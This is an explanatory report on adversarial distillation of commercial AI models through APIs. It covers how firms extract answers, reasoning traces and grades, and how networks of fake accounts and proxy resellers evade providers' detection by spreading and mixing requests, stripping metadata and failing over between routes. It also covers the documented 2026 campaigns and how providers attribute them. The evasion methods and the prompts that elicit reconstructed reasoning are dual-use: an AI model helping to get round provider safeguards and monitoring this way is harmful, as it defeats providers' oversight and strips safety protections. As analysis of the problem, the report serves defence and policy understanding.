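# Detecting and banning distillation through API accounts: fake-account networks, detection lag and the limits of company enforcement

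## Distillation through an API, and why providers forbid it

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually more capable or more expensive to run, and the developer hopes to give the student some of its ability without repeating all the work that went into the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but it becomes a problem when the teacher belongs to someone else.

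Many of the strongest models are available only as a paid service. A provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, runs a model and sells access to it through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests and receives answers. A request and its answer together are called an exchange. The customer never gets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, but it gets as much text as it pays for and can train another model on that text. Providers forbid customers to build rival models this way, but some rivals have apparently done it anyway. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing so.

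"Distillation" also has an older, stricter meaning. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used the term in 2015 for training a student model to match all of these probabilities. API customers can't do this because providers don't expose the necessary information, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI pointed out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. People now use the word when a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to predict them. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this.

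### What a distiller takes from an API

The simplest thing to take from a teacher model is its answers. Suppose a developer wants its own model to handle sales figures. The developer's software sends the teacher a shop's sales of 100 units in January, 140 in February and 90 in March, and requests the monthly average and the month furthest from it. The teacher's reply gives the average as 110 and the month as February, which was 30 units above average. The software saves the request as the input and the reply as the target, and the pair forms a complete training record.

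During training, the student assigns a probability to each token of the target in turn, given the input and the target's earlier tokens, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to raise those probabilities. The software does this by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the request, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's reply and p is the probability the student assigns to that token. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. A single record has almost no effect, but training on a large collection with varied numbers and wording can give the student a skill, which the developer selects by choosing what to ask the teacher.

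A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working through a problem. In the sales example, the trace would add the three figures to get 330, divide by three, and compare each month with the result. A student that trains on traces can imitate the method as well as the conclusion, which matters far more for a problem that takes pages of working than for an average. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, counted the extraction of such reasoning among the most urgent forms of the problem. Providers now mostly hide the traces or show only a summary, and distillers have looked for substitutes. Anthropic reported prompts that asked its model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The result is a reconstruction that may not match what the model did the first time, but a student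 can still train on it.

The last thing a distiller can get from a stronger model is help with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The stronger model can supply both the tasks and the scores. A short program can grade the sales question by checking for "110" and "February", but the conversion of a whole codebase into another programming language is harder to grade. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses that case to show why a developer would want a highly capable grader. The developer sends the teacher its student's attempt with a marking scheme and gets back a grade.

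A teacher can do only part of this work. In reinforcement learning, the student has to produce its own attempts, which the teacher's text cannot replace, and Lambert noted that producing them takes most of the computation. A distiller with too few chips can therefore use a model through an API to judge the attempts, but still has to run the training itself.

### Permitted and forbidden distillation

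None of these techniques is suspect in itself. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and says leading labs routinely shrink their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Lambert recalled that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributed much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from Opus. CNAS gives further examples. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator into smaller models with openly available weights, and OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions. The Allen Institute used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which accused six Chinese companies of malicious distillation in a joint advisory of September 2026, also accept that the technique is legitimate and useful in research.

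Distillation of a provider's model is adversarial when it is done without the provider's consent and against its terms, though definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum treats a breach of terms as common in adversarial distillation but not as part of its definition. CNAS reserves the phrase for extraction that serves a foreign adversary or companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. Under that definition, a Californian start-up that trained a rival chatbot on Claude's answers would be breaking its contract with Anthropic but would not be engaged in adversarial distillation.

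The providers' contracts forbid similar things. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the customer ownership of the outputs but forbid using the service to build a competing product or train competing models, reselling access without approval, and helping anyone else do these things. OpenAI also gives customers ownership of the output and, in the 2025 version of its services agreement, bars them from using it to develop competing models, with two exceptions. Customers may train models that classify or organise data if they keep those models to themselves, and they may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developing models that compete with the service and trying to extract or replicate any part of it. Anthropic's consumer terms, which cover people who use the chat app, are broader and forbid using the service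 to train any AI model.

So a customer can own a text and still have promised not to train a rival on it. Whether a given use breaks the promise depends on what the customer is building. In its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic allows customers to train summarisers, sentiment analysers and search tools on Claude's outputs, and prohibits general-purpose chatbots. A company could collect ten thousand of Claude's summaries and train a summariser on them within the rules, then break the rules by feeding the same ten thousand summaries to a chatbot. (The article is not quite consistent. Its list of prohibited uses includes "using Outputs as training targets for models", which read literally would rule out the summariser too. Presumably Anthropic means competing models.)

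The ban on training competing models also predates the current dispute with China. Lambert recalls American academics and open-model developers worrying about it in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded during 2024, and he knows of no action against any of the smaller developers.

Regional restrictions, by contrast, exclude customers regardless of intent. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended the exclusion to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic argued mainly that authoritarian governments can compel such companies to share data or assist intelligence services, but it also named distillation as a risk. OpenAI and Google also limit their services to listed countries or regions. The Irish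 broadcaster RTÉ reported that ChatGPT is also unavailable in China, but that some people there reach it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

A lab in Beijing therefore breaks the rules by using Claude for any purpose, not only to collect training data. This makes the regional rule easier to enforce than the ban on training competitors, because the provider only has to find out who the customer is, not what the customer did with the answers, though both are hard to establish when the customer lies.

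### The providers' reasons, and two replies

Providers give two reasons for the prohibition, the first of which is lost investment. Anthropic objects that customers who train competing models on Claude are using Anthropic's infrastructure and spending to undercut it. It argues that a distiller can acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. OpenAI made the same complaint in a February 2026 memo to US lawmakers. It accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes the memo, in which OpenAI granted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to its use for creating "imitation frontier AI models". How much a rival saves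 through distillation is disputed.

Providers also forbid distillation for safety reasons. They test their models before release, train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and monitor how customers use them. A student can pick up the teacher's skill without any of these safeguards. A training record about sales figures contains nothing about when to refuse, and the provider's monitoring runs on the provider's own systems, so copying outputs doesn't reproduce it. If the distiller then publishes the student's weights, nobody can monitor how the student is used. Anthropic says distilled models are "unlikely" to retain the safeguards. "Unlikely" is the right word because the outcome depends partly on the distiller, who could add new safeguards.

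The commercial reason fits the contracts better than the safety reason does. A rival that distilled Claude would be in breach even if it added excellent safeguards to the resulting model, while a permitted summariser may have none. A summariser can't do much harm, but the difference helps explain why some people distrust the safety argument, even if it doesn't make the argument insincere. *Open platforms beat power plays*, published in June 2026 in the newsletter The Batch, complained that Anthropic had used "safety" arguments to hinder potential competitors.

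A blunter reply is that the providers did much the same thing themselves when they trained their models on enormous quantities of other people's writing, often without asking. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, compared the accusations with Anthropic's own record. Authors had accused the company of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, and in September 2025 it settled their lawsuit for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. Anthropic has also faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument in September 2026. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that a ministry spokesperson called the US accusations a double standard and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers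 everywhere use, including American ones.

The charge weakens the investment argument. If it is wrong to build a product on somebody else's costly work without consent, novelists whose books were used to train the providers' models had the same complaint earlier. Providers defend their own data collection as fair use, a doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without a licence, and they can add that a distiller who opens fake accounts has broken an explicit agreement. That legal difference is real, but it does less to answer the moral complaint, because the novelists never got the chance to set terms. The charge doesn't affect the safety argument, because a student model that will help with a cyberattack is equally dangerous whether or not its teacher's makers paid for their books.

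The second reply is that most distillation is "rather benign," as Lambert put it in Interconnects. He described developers running large amounts of existing text through a strong model to refine it, and keeping a small amount of good training data. Many providers' models can do this, though one tends to be best at any given moment. CNAS, however, counts data cleaning as a method of adversarial distillation, and describes developers using American models to remove duplicates and subtle reasoning errors from their training sets.

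Using a provider's model to clean data for a competing model looks like a breach on any natural reading of the terms. But deleting duplicate web pages transfers very little of what makes the provider's model special, and certainly less than writing out solutions to hard programming problems. A count of exchanges doesn't distinguish between these uses. When a provider announces that a rival took millions of exchanges, the figure measures the extent of the unauthorised use, but not how much ability the rival gained from it.

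### Why a single request is no evidence

Distillers buy the same product as other customers, and their requests can look the same. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen distillers use, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data, with "complete and transparent reasoning". A consultancy might send the same prompt, and Anthropic concedes that it may seem benign on its own. Requests for grading are no more revealing, because a firm testing its customer-service chatbot and a lab doing reinforcement learning will both ask a stronger model to score replies against a marking scheme. According to Semafor, OpenAI looks for users who score responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data, but honest customers also do at least the first and last of these.

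The customer breaks the contract later, by training a model on the answers using computers the provider cannot see. Until then, the provider can judge only by the requests, which are more informative in bulk. Anthropic saw variations of the data-analyst prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. If one account had sent them all, the pattern would have been visible in a single customer's history.

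## How networks of fake accounts get and keep access

Distillers avoid leaving such a history by spreading their requests over many accounts. According to Anthropic, the three companies it accused in February 2026 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 per account. A programmer who works with Claude all day could reach that number in a few weeks. Some of the accounts were no doubt much busier than others, but distillers can also send far fewer requests per account. Johnson reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that on 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern. That is an average of four prompts per user, though OpenAI wasn't sure that all the activity was related.

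### The Sybil problem

Many of a provider's limits apply to each account, such as a cap on requests per minute or one free trial, so a person can get more access by opening more accounts. In 2002 John Douceur, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, described the same weakness in peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work or storage. If a network can't tell whether two identities belong to the same person, one person can pose as a thousand participants and take a thousand shares. Douceur called this the Sybil attack and argued that no network can rule it out in realistic conditions unless a trusted authority vouches for the identities.

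A provider decides who gets an account, but it can only keep out fake-account networks if it can recognise when two applicants are the same organisation. A new phone number and payment card are enough to make them look different.

The operator has the advantage because it can open more accounts, however few exchanges each one yields. If an account costs c to open and yields q exchanges before the provider closes it, n accounts yield nq exchanges and add c/q to the cost of each exchange. In an invented example, an account that costs $2 and yields 1,000 exchanges adds a fifth of a cent per exchange. If the provider halves the number of exchanges allowed per account, the operator pays two-fifths of a cent, and every honest customer loses half of their allowance. Raising c makes more sense, because an honest customer usually needs only one account.

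The use of free tiers shows how common it has become to pool accounts to get around usage limits. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that turn the free tiers of chatbots and coding tools into an API for other software. They traced 1,588 paths from these projects to the underlying services. On 304 of the paths (about 19%), the software could choose between accounts or rotate them, so a person with ten accounts could use ten allowances. Each request passes the provider's check on its account, even when the combined use far exceeds one user's allowance. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could examine, 35 restrict the use of multiple accounts or repeated claims on a free offer. Most people who run this software probably want free AI and have no interest in training a rival model. But 93% of the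 projects were new in 2026, so the tools for pooling accounts are spreading quickly.

### The supply chain

A lab that wants training data can run the accounts itself. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that StepFun, one of the six Chinese companies in the American agencies' advisory, relied on pools of employee accounts and balanced sessions across them. A lab can also buy access from a proxy reseller, an unauthorised service that sells access to a provider's models through accounts it controls. Chinese developers call these services transfer stations (中转站), a term the agencies adopted.

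The reseller in turn depends on other businesses, and almost nobody runs every part of the trade. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, traces how the parts fit together, partly through informal conversations. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or acquire existing ones. Other suppliers provide the foreign phone numbers and payment cards needed to sign up. The transfer station puts the accounts behind a server outside China that forwards customers' requests to the provider and returns the answers. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. They include individual developers, companies, people who build apps on the service, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale.

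At sign-up, the provider sees a phone number, a card and a billing address. All three may be genuine but belong to someone who will never use the account. If a merchant then sells the account to a transfer station, the sale happens on a marketplace or in a private chat, where the provider can't see it.

Once the account is in use, the provider sees the full text of every request, the account it came from and the network address of the reseller's server, but not the customer's own address. The provider cannot tell from a single request whether ten people share the account or one person uses fifty. The reseller can read everything its customers send and receive, so it knows much more about them than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

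The lab using the network is the hardest party to identify. The provider receives the lab's prompts intact but sees its name only if someone is careless. For example, Anthropic traced some of the accounts it blamed on DeepSeek to individual researchers through request metadata, the technical details that accompany a request. The agencies describe automated systems that remove such details before requests leave the lab's control, according to SecureWorld.

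### The routes to a model

A model developer can see the most about its customers on its own API, where it handles registration, payment and traffic. Anthropic found that account networks also spread their requests over third-party cloud platforms. On these platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, a cloud company sells access to models from several developers. The cloud company registers and bills the customers, so the developer depends on it to notice signs of a network, such as two hundred new customers using the same payment card.

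Aggregators such as OpenRouter put many providers' models behind one interface, so a customer can switch between Claude and GPT without opening an account with either maker. OpenRouter is a legitimate business with known owners, but this arrangement also suits distillers. The NSA, CISA and FBI warned that third-party aggregators automatically obscure details about the user, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the same happens to requests sent through cloud providers. Intermediaries may have ordinary reasons for this, such as protecting customers' privacy or keeping their customer list from a supplier, but the model provider can still end up seeing many people's requests under one business account.

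The last route is the premium subscription. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a heavy user can get far more out of a subscription than the same money would buy through the API, which charges by the token. The agencies accuse Chinese companies of buying these subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Qian describes resellers dividing one $200 plan among several customers, each with an hourly quota of tokens. To the provider, a shared account looks like one very heavy user, perhaps connecting from many IP addresses. A single engineer who travels, uses a VPN and leaves a coding agent running overnight could look much the same.

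Anthropic found that fraudsters most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and has tightened verification for all three. It didn't explain why, but discounts are probably part of the reason, since Qian lists the resale of cheap corporate and educational access among the resellers' sources of profit. Applicants are also hard to check, because a new company has no trading history and a student may have little to show beyond a university email address.

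### The resale market

Qian found transfer stations charging about one yuan for tokens officially priced at one dollar, and put the usual discount at 70–90%. Lenhard, a software engineer who encountered the trade while working on an AI gateway, reported even lower prices in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (2026). The ten cheapest of the 49 resellers ranked there had median discounts of 94–98% from official prices. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

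Resellers could not pay Anthropic's list price and stay in business at the prices they charge. They save money partly by using shared subscriptions, free sign-up credits and other people's unused quotas. Some accounts run on stolen or fraudulent cards and cost the reseller almost nothing, though Qian could not establish how large a share these make up. The rest of the saving comes at the expense of customers, who may be getting a different model from the one advertised.

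*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "shadow APIs" supply the models they advertise. It defines a shadow API as a service that sells access to a restricted model through its own credentials, bypasses regional limits and doesn't disclose where its requests go. This excludes authorised clouds and aggregators that disclose their routing. The study tested eight models at each of three popular services, using questions whose answers work as a fingerprint. Eleven of the 24 didn't match the advertised model, and three more deviated noticeably. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through all three shadow APIs. The fingerprints are probabilistic and the audit covered only three services, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points.

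Customers can also pay for tokens they never sent. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) compared resellers with the official API on identical requests and found five that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. These extra tokens can make the total bill larger even when the price per token is low.

If a lab buys a million "Claude" answers from a dishonest reseller, some may come from a cheaper model, possibly a Chinese one, and the lab will train its own model on them. The agencies reported that distillers run elaborate quality checks to detect whether a provider has tampered with its answers. Presumably the same checks also help them catch dishonest resellers.

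Most buyers seem to want the models for everyday work such as coding and research, rather than for training data. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Qian lists professors, students and hobbyists among the buyers. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024 and identified 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 had used a shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in the code of 187 papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are unavailable.

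Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of the whole market, but it is not small or especially secretive. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building where six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other American models. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers over eight days and that the count later passed 80,000. Because this counts machines rather than businesses, it doesn't mean there are 80,000 resellers.

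Team Cymru found 17 relays that had sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the traffic and did not claim to have confirmed distillation. Coding agents would produce a similar ratio, because they send long files and the conversation so far with each request and may get back a few changed lines. The ratio is therefore weaker evidence of distillation than some have taken it to be. A lab collecting long worked solutions to short problems should show the opposite pattern, although a lab using Claude as a grader might not.

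Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 proxy services and found that 40% accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected Chinese links rose in the days after American companies released new models. Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledged that it could not confirm the cause from its data. A lab hurrying to distil the new model would explain the rise, but so would engineers like those WIRED met, who were eager to try each new Claude model.

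### Why the networks are hard to remove

Anthropic calls these account networks "hydra clusters", after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when one was cut off. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic didn't specify whether these were among the 24,000 accounts it attributed to the three campaigns. If they were, one reseller supplied most of those 24,000.

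A network of that breadth has no single point of failure. Closing one account removes a twenty-thousandth of it, and losing one server does about as little damage. Team Cymru found its first batch of relays on 457 different hosting networks, and no hosting company accounted for more than about 11% of them. The owners are also hard to pursue, because 15 of the 17 services in Zhang and colleagues' study belonged to individuals who didn't disclose their identities. The relays do have similar software, and all but 58 of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs published by the same developer. This probably helped Team Cymru find them, but anyone can copy free software, and users had already made more than 8,000 copies of the newer program's code.

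When Anthropic bans an account, a new one takes its place, and Qian reports that suppliers can have a whole new proxy running within hours. The network can recover this way because its work is divided among separate businesses. If a provider drives one transfer station out of business, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude, so another reseller can connect them. Resellers often disappear anyway. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing, but the market continued. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad despite American labs' tighter controls, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

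The network with 20,000 accounts also mixed distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers, which Anthropic says made detection harder. If a lab sent 100,000 prompts through such a network and the software distributed them evenly, each account would carry only five, scattered among requests such as homework questions and website fixes. An employee of the provider who looked at one of these accounts would see what appeared to be an ordinary customer using the model for various tasks.

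Qian thinks American officials and Anthropic are wrong to treat these networks as something Chinese labs designed for extracting models. She says a much larger public market came first, and the labs are some of its customers. I think the evidence above mostly supports her, and Anthropic's own description of commercial resellers with mixed traffic is fairly close to hers.

 The size of a network therefore says little about how much distillation passes through it.

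Finally, the agencies describe automated failover, in which the software sends the next request by another pathway when a provider blocks one. SecureWorld adds that the distillers run central systems that cover several models and providers and also choose pathways by price. If Anthropic closes an account on its own API and the work moves to a cloud platform, Anthropic may see only that a customer has stopped sending requests, which customers do for many reasons. Companies use the same kind of relay to store repeated queries and cut their token costs, as Cimpanu noted in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (2026), so a provider can't treat every relay as hostile.

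A lab might not need to send requests itself. A reseller can store every exchange that passes through its transfer station, including long programming sessions in which a human has corrected the model and confirmed that the result works. Such records are excellent training data. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from the logs.

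Qian cites these claims but stresses that nobody has verified whether resellers systematically collect and sell logs, or to whom. Collections of Claude's reasoning outputs with no clear source do circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. If a lab bought such logs, the model's provider would find no prompts written for distillation, because the requests would have come from ordinary programmers working on their own code.

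## What the documented campaigns took and who was blamed

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought logs of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. The users had reached Claude through apps and routing services. Anthropic gave no figure for these purchases.

Between February and September 2026, American providers or government agencies accused eight Chinese companies, including SenseTime, of distillation. OpenAI was the first, sending a memo about DeepSeek to the House committee on China on 12 February. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun complaining in private about a year earlier, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Google described a campaign against its Gemini models at about the same time as the memo, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on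 23 February. Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba on 10 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

Three more disclosures came in September. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, Anthropic published the threat report that covers SenseTime, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on the 30th, described a campaign the company had stopped in July.

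| Accuser, 2026 | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February memo | DeepSeek | No figure | No figure | Outputs for training R1's successor | Accounts and code linked to DeepSeek employees |
| Google, February | Nobody named | No figure | Over 100,000 prompts | Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English | One quoted instruction |
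| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, censorship-safe rewrites | Metadata traced to researchers; shared payments |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata matching senior staff's public profiles |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, product roadmap |
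| Anthropic, June letter | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning | Operators described as affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Over 151 million | Written-out reasoning, coding, long tasks | Description of the collection system |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces | Description of rerouted customer requests |
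| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | No figure | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces | Description of rerouted customer requests |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 in one ten-day run | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, cyber skills | Description of the collection system |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading | Description of replayed user sessions |
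| Anthropic, September | SenseTime, MiniMax | No figure | No figure | Other people's conversations with Claude | Bought transcripts; a proxy service behind a shell company |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | No figure | "Millions" in all | Reasoning, coding, agentic work and more | Lists of models and skills |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | 15,000 users | 16,000 prompts in two days | Protected reasoning | No technical evidence |

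### What the distillers collected

Most of the campaigns targeted coding, the reasoning behind the model's answers, and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Some also had narrower aims. The 100,000 prompts sent to Gemini told it to think in the user's own language, and Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in other languages. Google says its systems recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning traces, so the number of prompts measures the size of the attempt rather than how much the attackers obtained.

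DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies in Anthropic's February report, and it took the least. Its 150,000 exchanges made up less than 1% of the total, compared with almost 80% for MiniMax. In some exchanges, DeepSeek had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

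By July, DeepSeek was sending far more. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days, a rate that would exceed DeepSeek's February total about every four hours. The two counts don't show how much its distillation grew, because Anthropic didn't give the period covered by the February count and may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic.

The same doubt applies to Alibaba, which accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted in its September report. Alibaba's software added a fixed prompt to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. According to Anthropic, Alibaba then turned the results into fine-tuning records for three generations of its Qwen models. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

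Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba can't be added together because the periods they cover overlap by about five weeks. The June letter covers 22 April to 5 June, and the September report covers May to July. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell within the overlap, the September total includes at least 122 million more. If those all came between 6 June and the end of July, Alibaba sent about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. The September report doesn't show whether Alibaba sent much more after Anthropic complained to the Senate or Anthropic later linked earlier traffic to Alibaba that it had missed.

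Moonshot and DeepSeek also used their own customers' requests as prompts. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude and passed Claude's replies back as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, about 55 per account. DeepSeek identified people using its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and forwarded some of their requests to Claude. Both companies saw how Claude handled real work, which is hard to invent in bulk, and both also extracted reasoning traces. Moonshot kept at least some of the forwarded exchanges for training.

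The customers apparently did not know that their data was going to an American company. Anthropic describes one user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who submitted surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to what looked like Kimi. The footage went to the American company, and DeepSeek forwarded live login details for a Russian government database in the same way.

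Xiaomi did something similar after the fact. It saved its users' sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude, but Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi gave those users Claude's answers. Most of this traffic came as a free trial of a new MiMo model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial to gather material, though companies also offer free trials to win customers.

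Zhipu sent Claude more than 3 million exchanges in ten days in June. Anthropic says most of them were for cleaning up text that Zhipu had already distilled, so the number of new answers Zhipu obtained was much smaller. Zhipu also wanted to improve its models' hacking skills before it released GLM 5.3. It tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then collected answers from another American company's top model and had the older Claude Opus 4.6 grade them.

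### How a provider decides who is responsible

To attribute a campaign, a provider must work out which accounts belong together and then who is using them. Payment and timing data help mainly with the first step. The accounts Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Anthropic took this as a sign of load balancing, but a reseller with no connection to DeepSeek would leave the same signs.

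Anthropic also compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. This helps if someone managing the fake accounts logs in from an address the provider has seen before. A case in the biology section of the September report shows both the method and its weakness. Anthropic was investigating an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, and found that its operator logged in through proxies shared with a banned account farm. The proxies led Anthropic to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had written the application.

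Request metadata can help identify the person using an account. Anthropic matched metadata from the Moonshot campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though it didn't say which details matched. As a hypothetical example, a coding tool might send the name of the folder an engineer is working in. If that name includes a username the engineer also uses on a public code-sharing site, the provider can link the account to the engineer and the engineer to an employer.

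Such a match is good evidence that a Moonshot employee was involved, but weaker evidence that Moonshot ordered the work, because many engineers at Chinese companies use Claude for their own coding. The volume strengthens the case that Moonshot ordered it. Its 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account, and it is hard to see why a few employees would need that many for personal use.

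Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with the company's public product roadmap. Timing is supporting evidence at best, since AI companies now release models so often that a burst of traffic will usually fall shortly before some company's launch. Anthropic also had other evidence in this case, including metadata and infrastructure details. It says industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some of the February cases, but it doesn't identify the partners or the cases.

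In September Anthropic seems to have had a better source of information, because the labs were using Claude for programming. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. Alibaba used Claude to build training environments and to research new model designs. Engineers who ask a coding assistant for help show it their code, file names and plans. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows which Qwen models Alibaba trained on Claude's reasoning, but it probably learned this partly from these coding sessions.

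Shared networks make each company's total less certain. Some accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to attribute individual requests as well as accounts, and a mistake would count one company's exchanges toward another's total.

### How far outsiders can check

Outsiders can check almost none of this. The evidence is in the providers' logs and payment records, which they can't simply publish because the files also contain other customers' data. Anthropic says it made its attributions with "high confidence", but readers can't test that claim.

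Anthropic could have released more than it did. In the same September report, it listed the domain names, a server address and the app packages behind a network of fake dating apps, so other investigators can look them up. It gave no such list for any of the distillation campaigns. It also accused MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company, on the grounds that the service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. But it didn't give the shell company's name, which a journalist could use to search company registers for the owners.

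OpenAI has disclosed less. In its February memo, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its restrictions, using "obfuscated third-party routers", and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI didn't say how it had connected the accounts with the employees.

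The July campaign is harder to assess. OpenAI said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but did not attribute the wider group of 15,000 users to anyone. Johnson found no technical evidence or reasoning for the Moonshot link in OpenAI's post, and the company declined to provide any "for security reasons".

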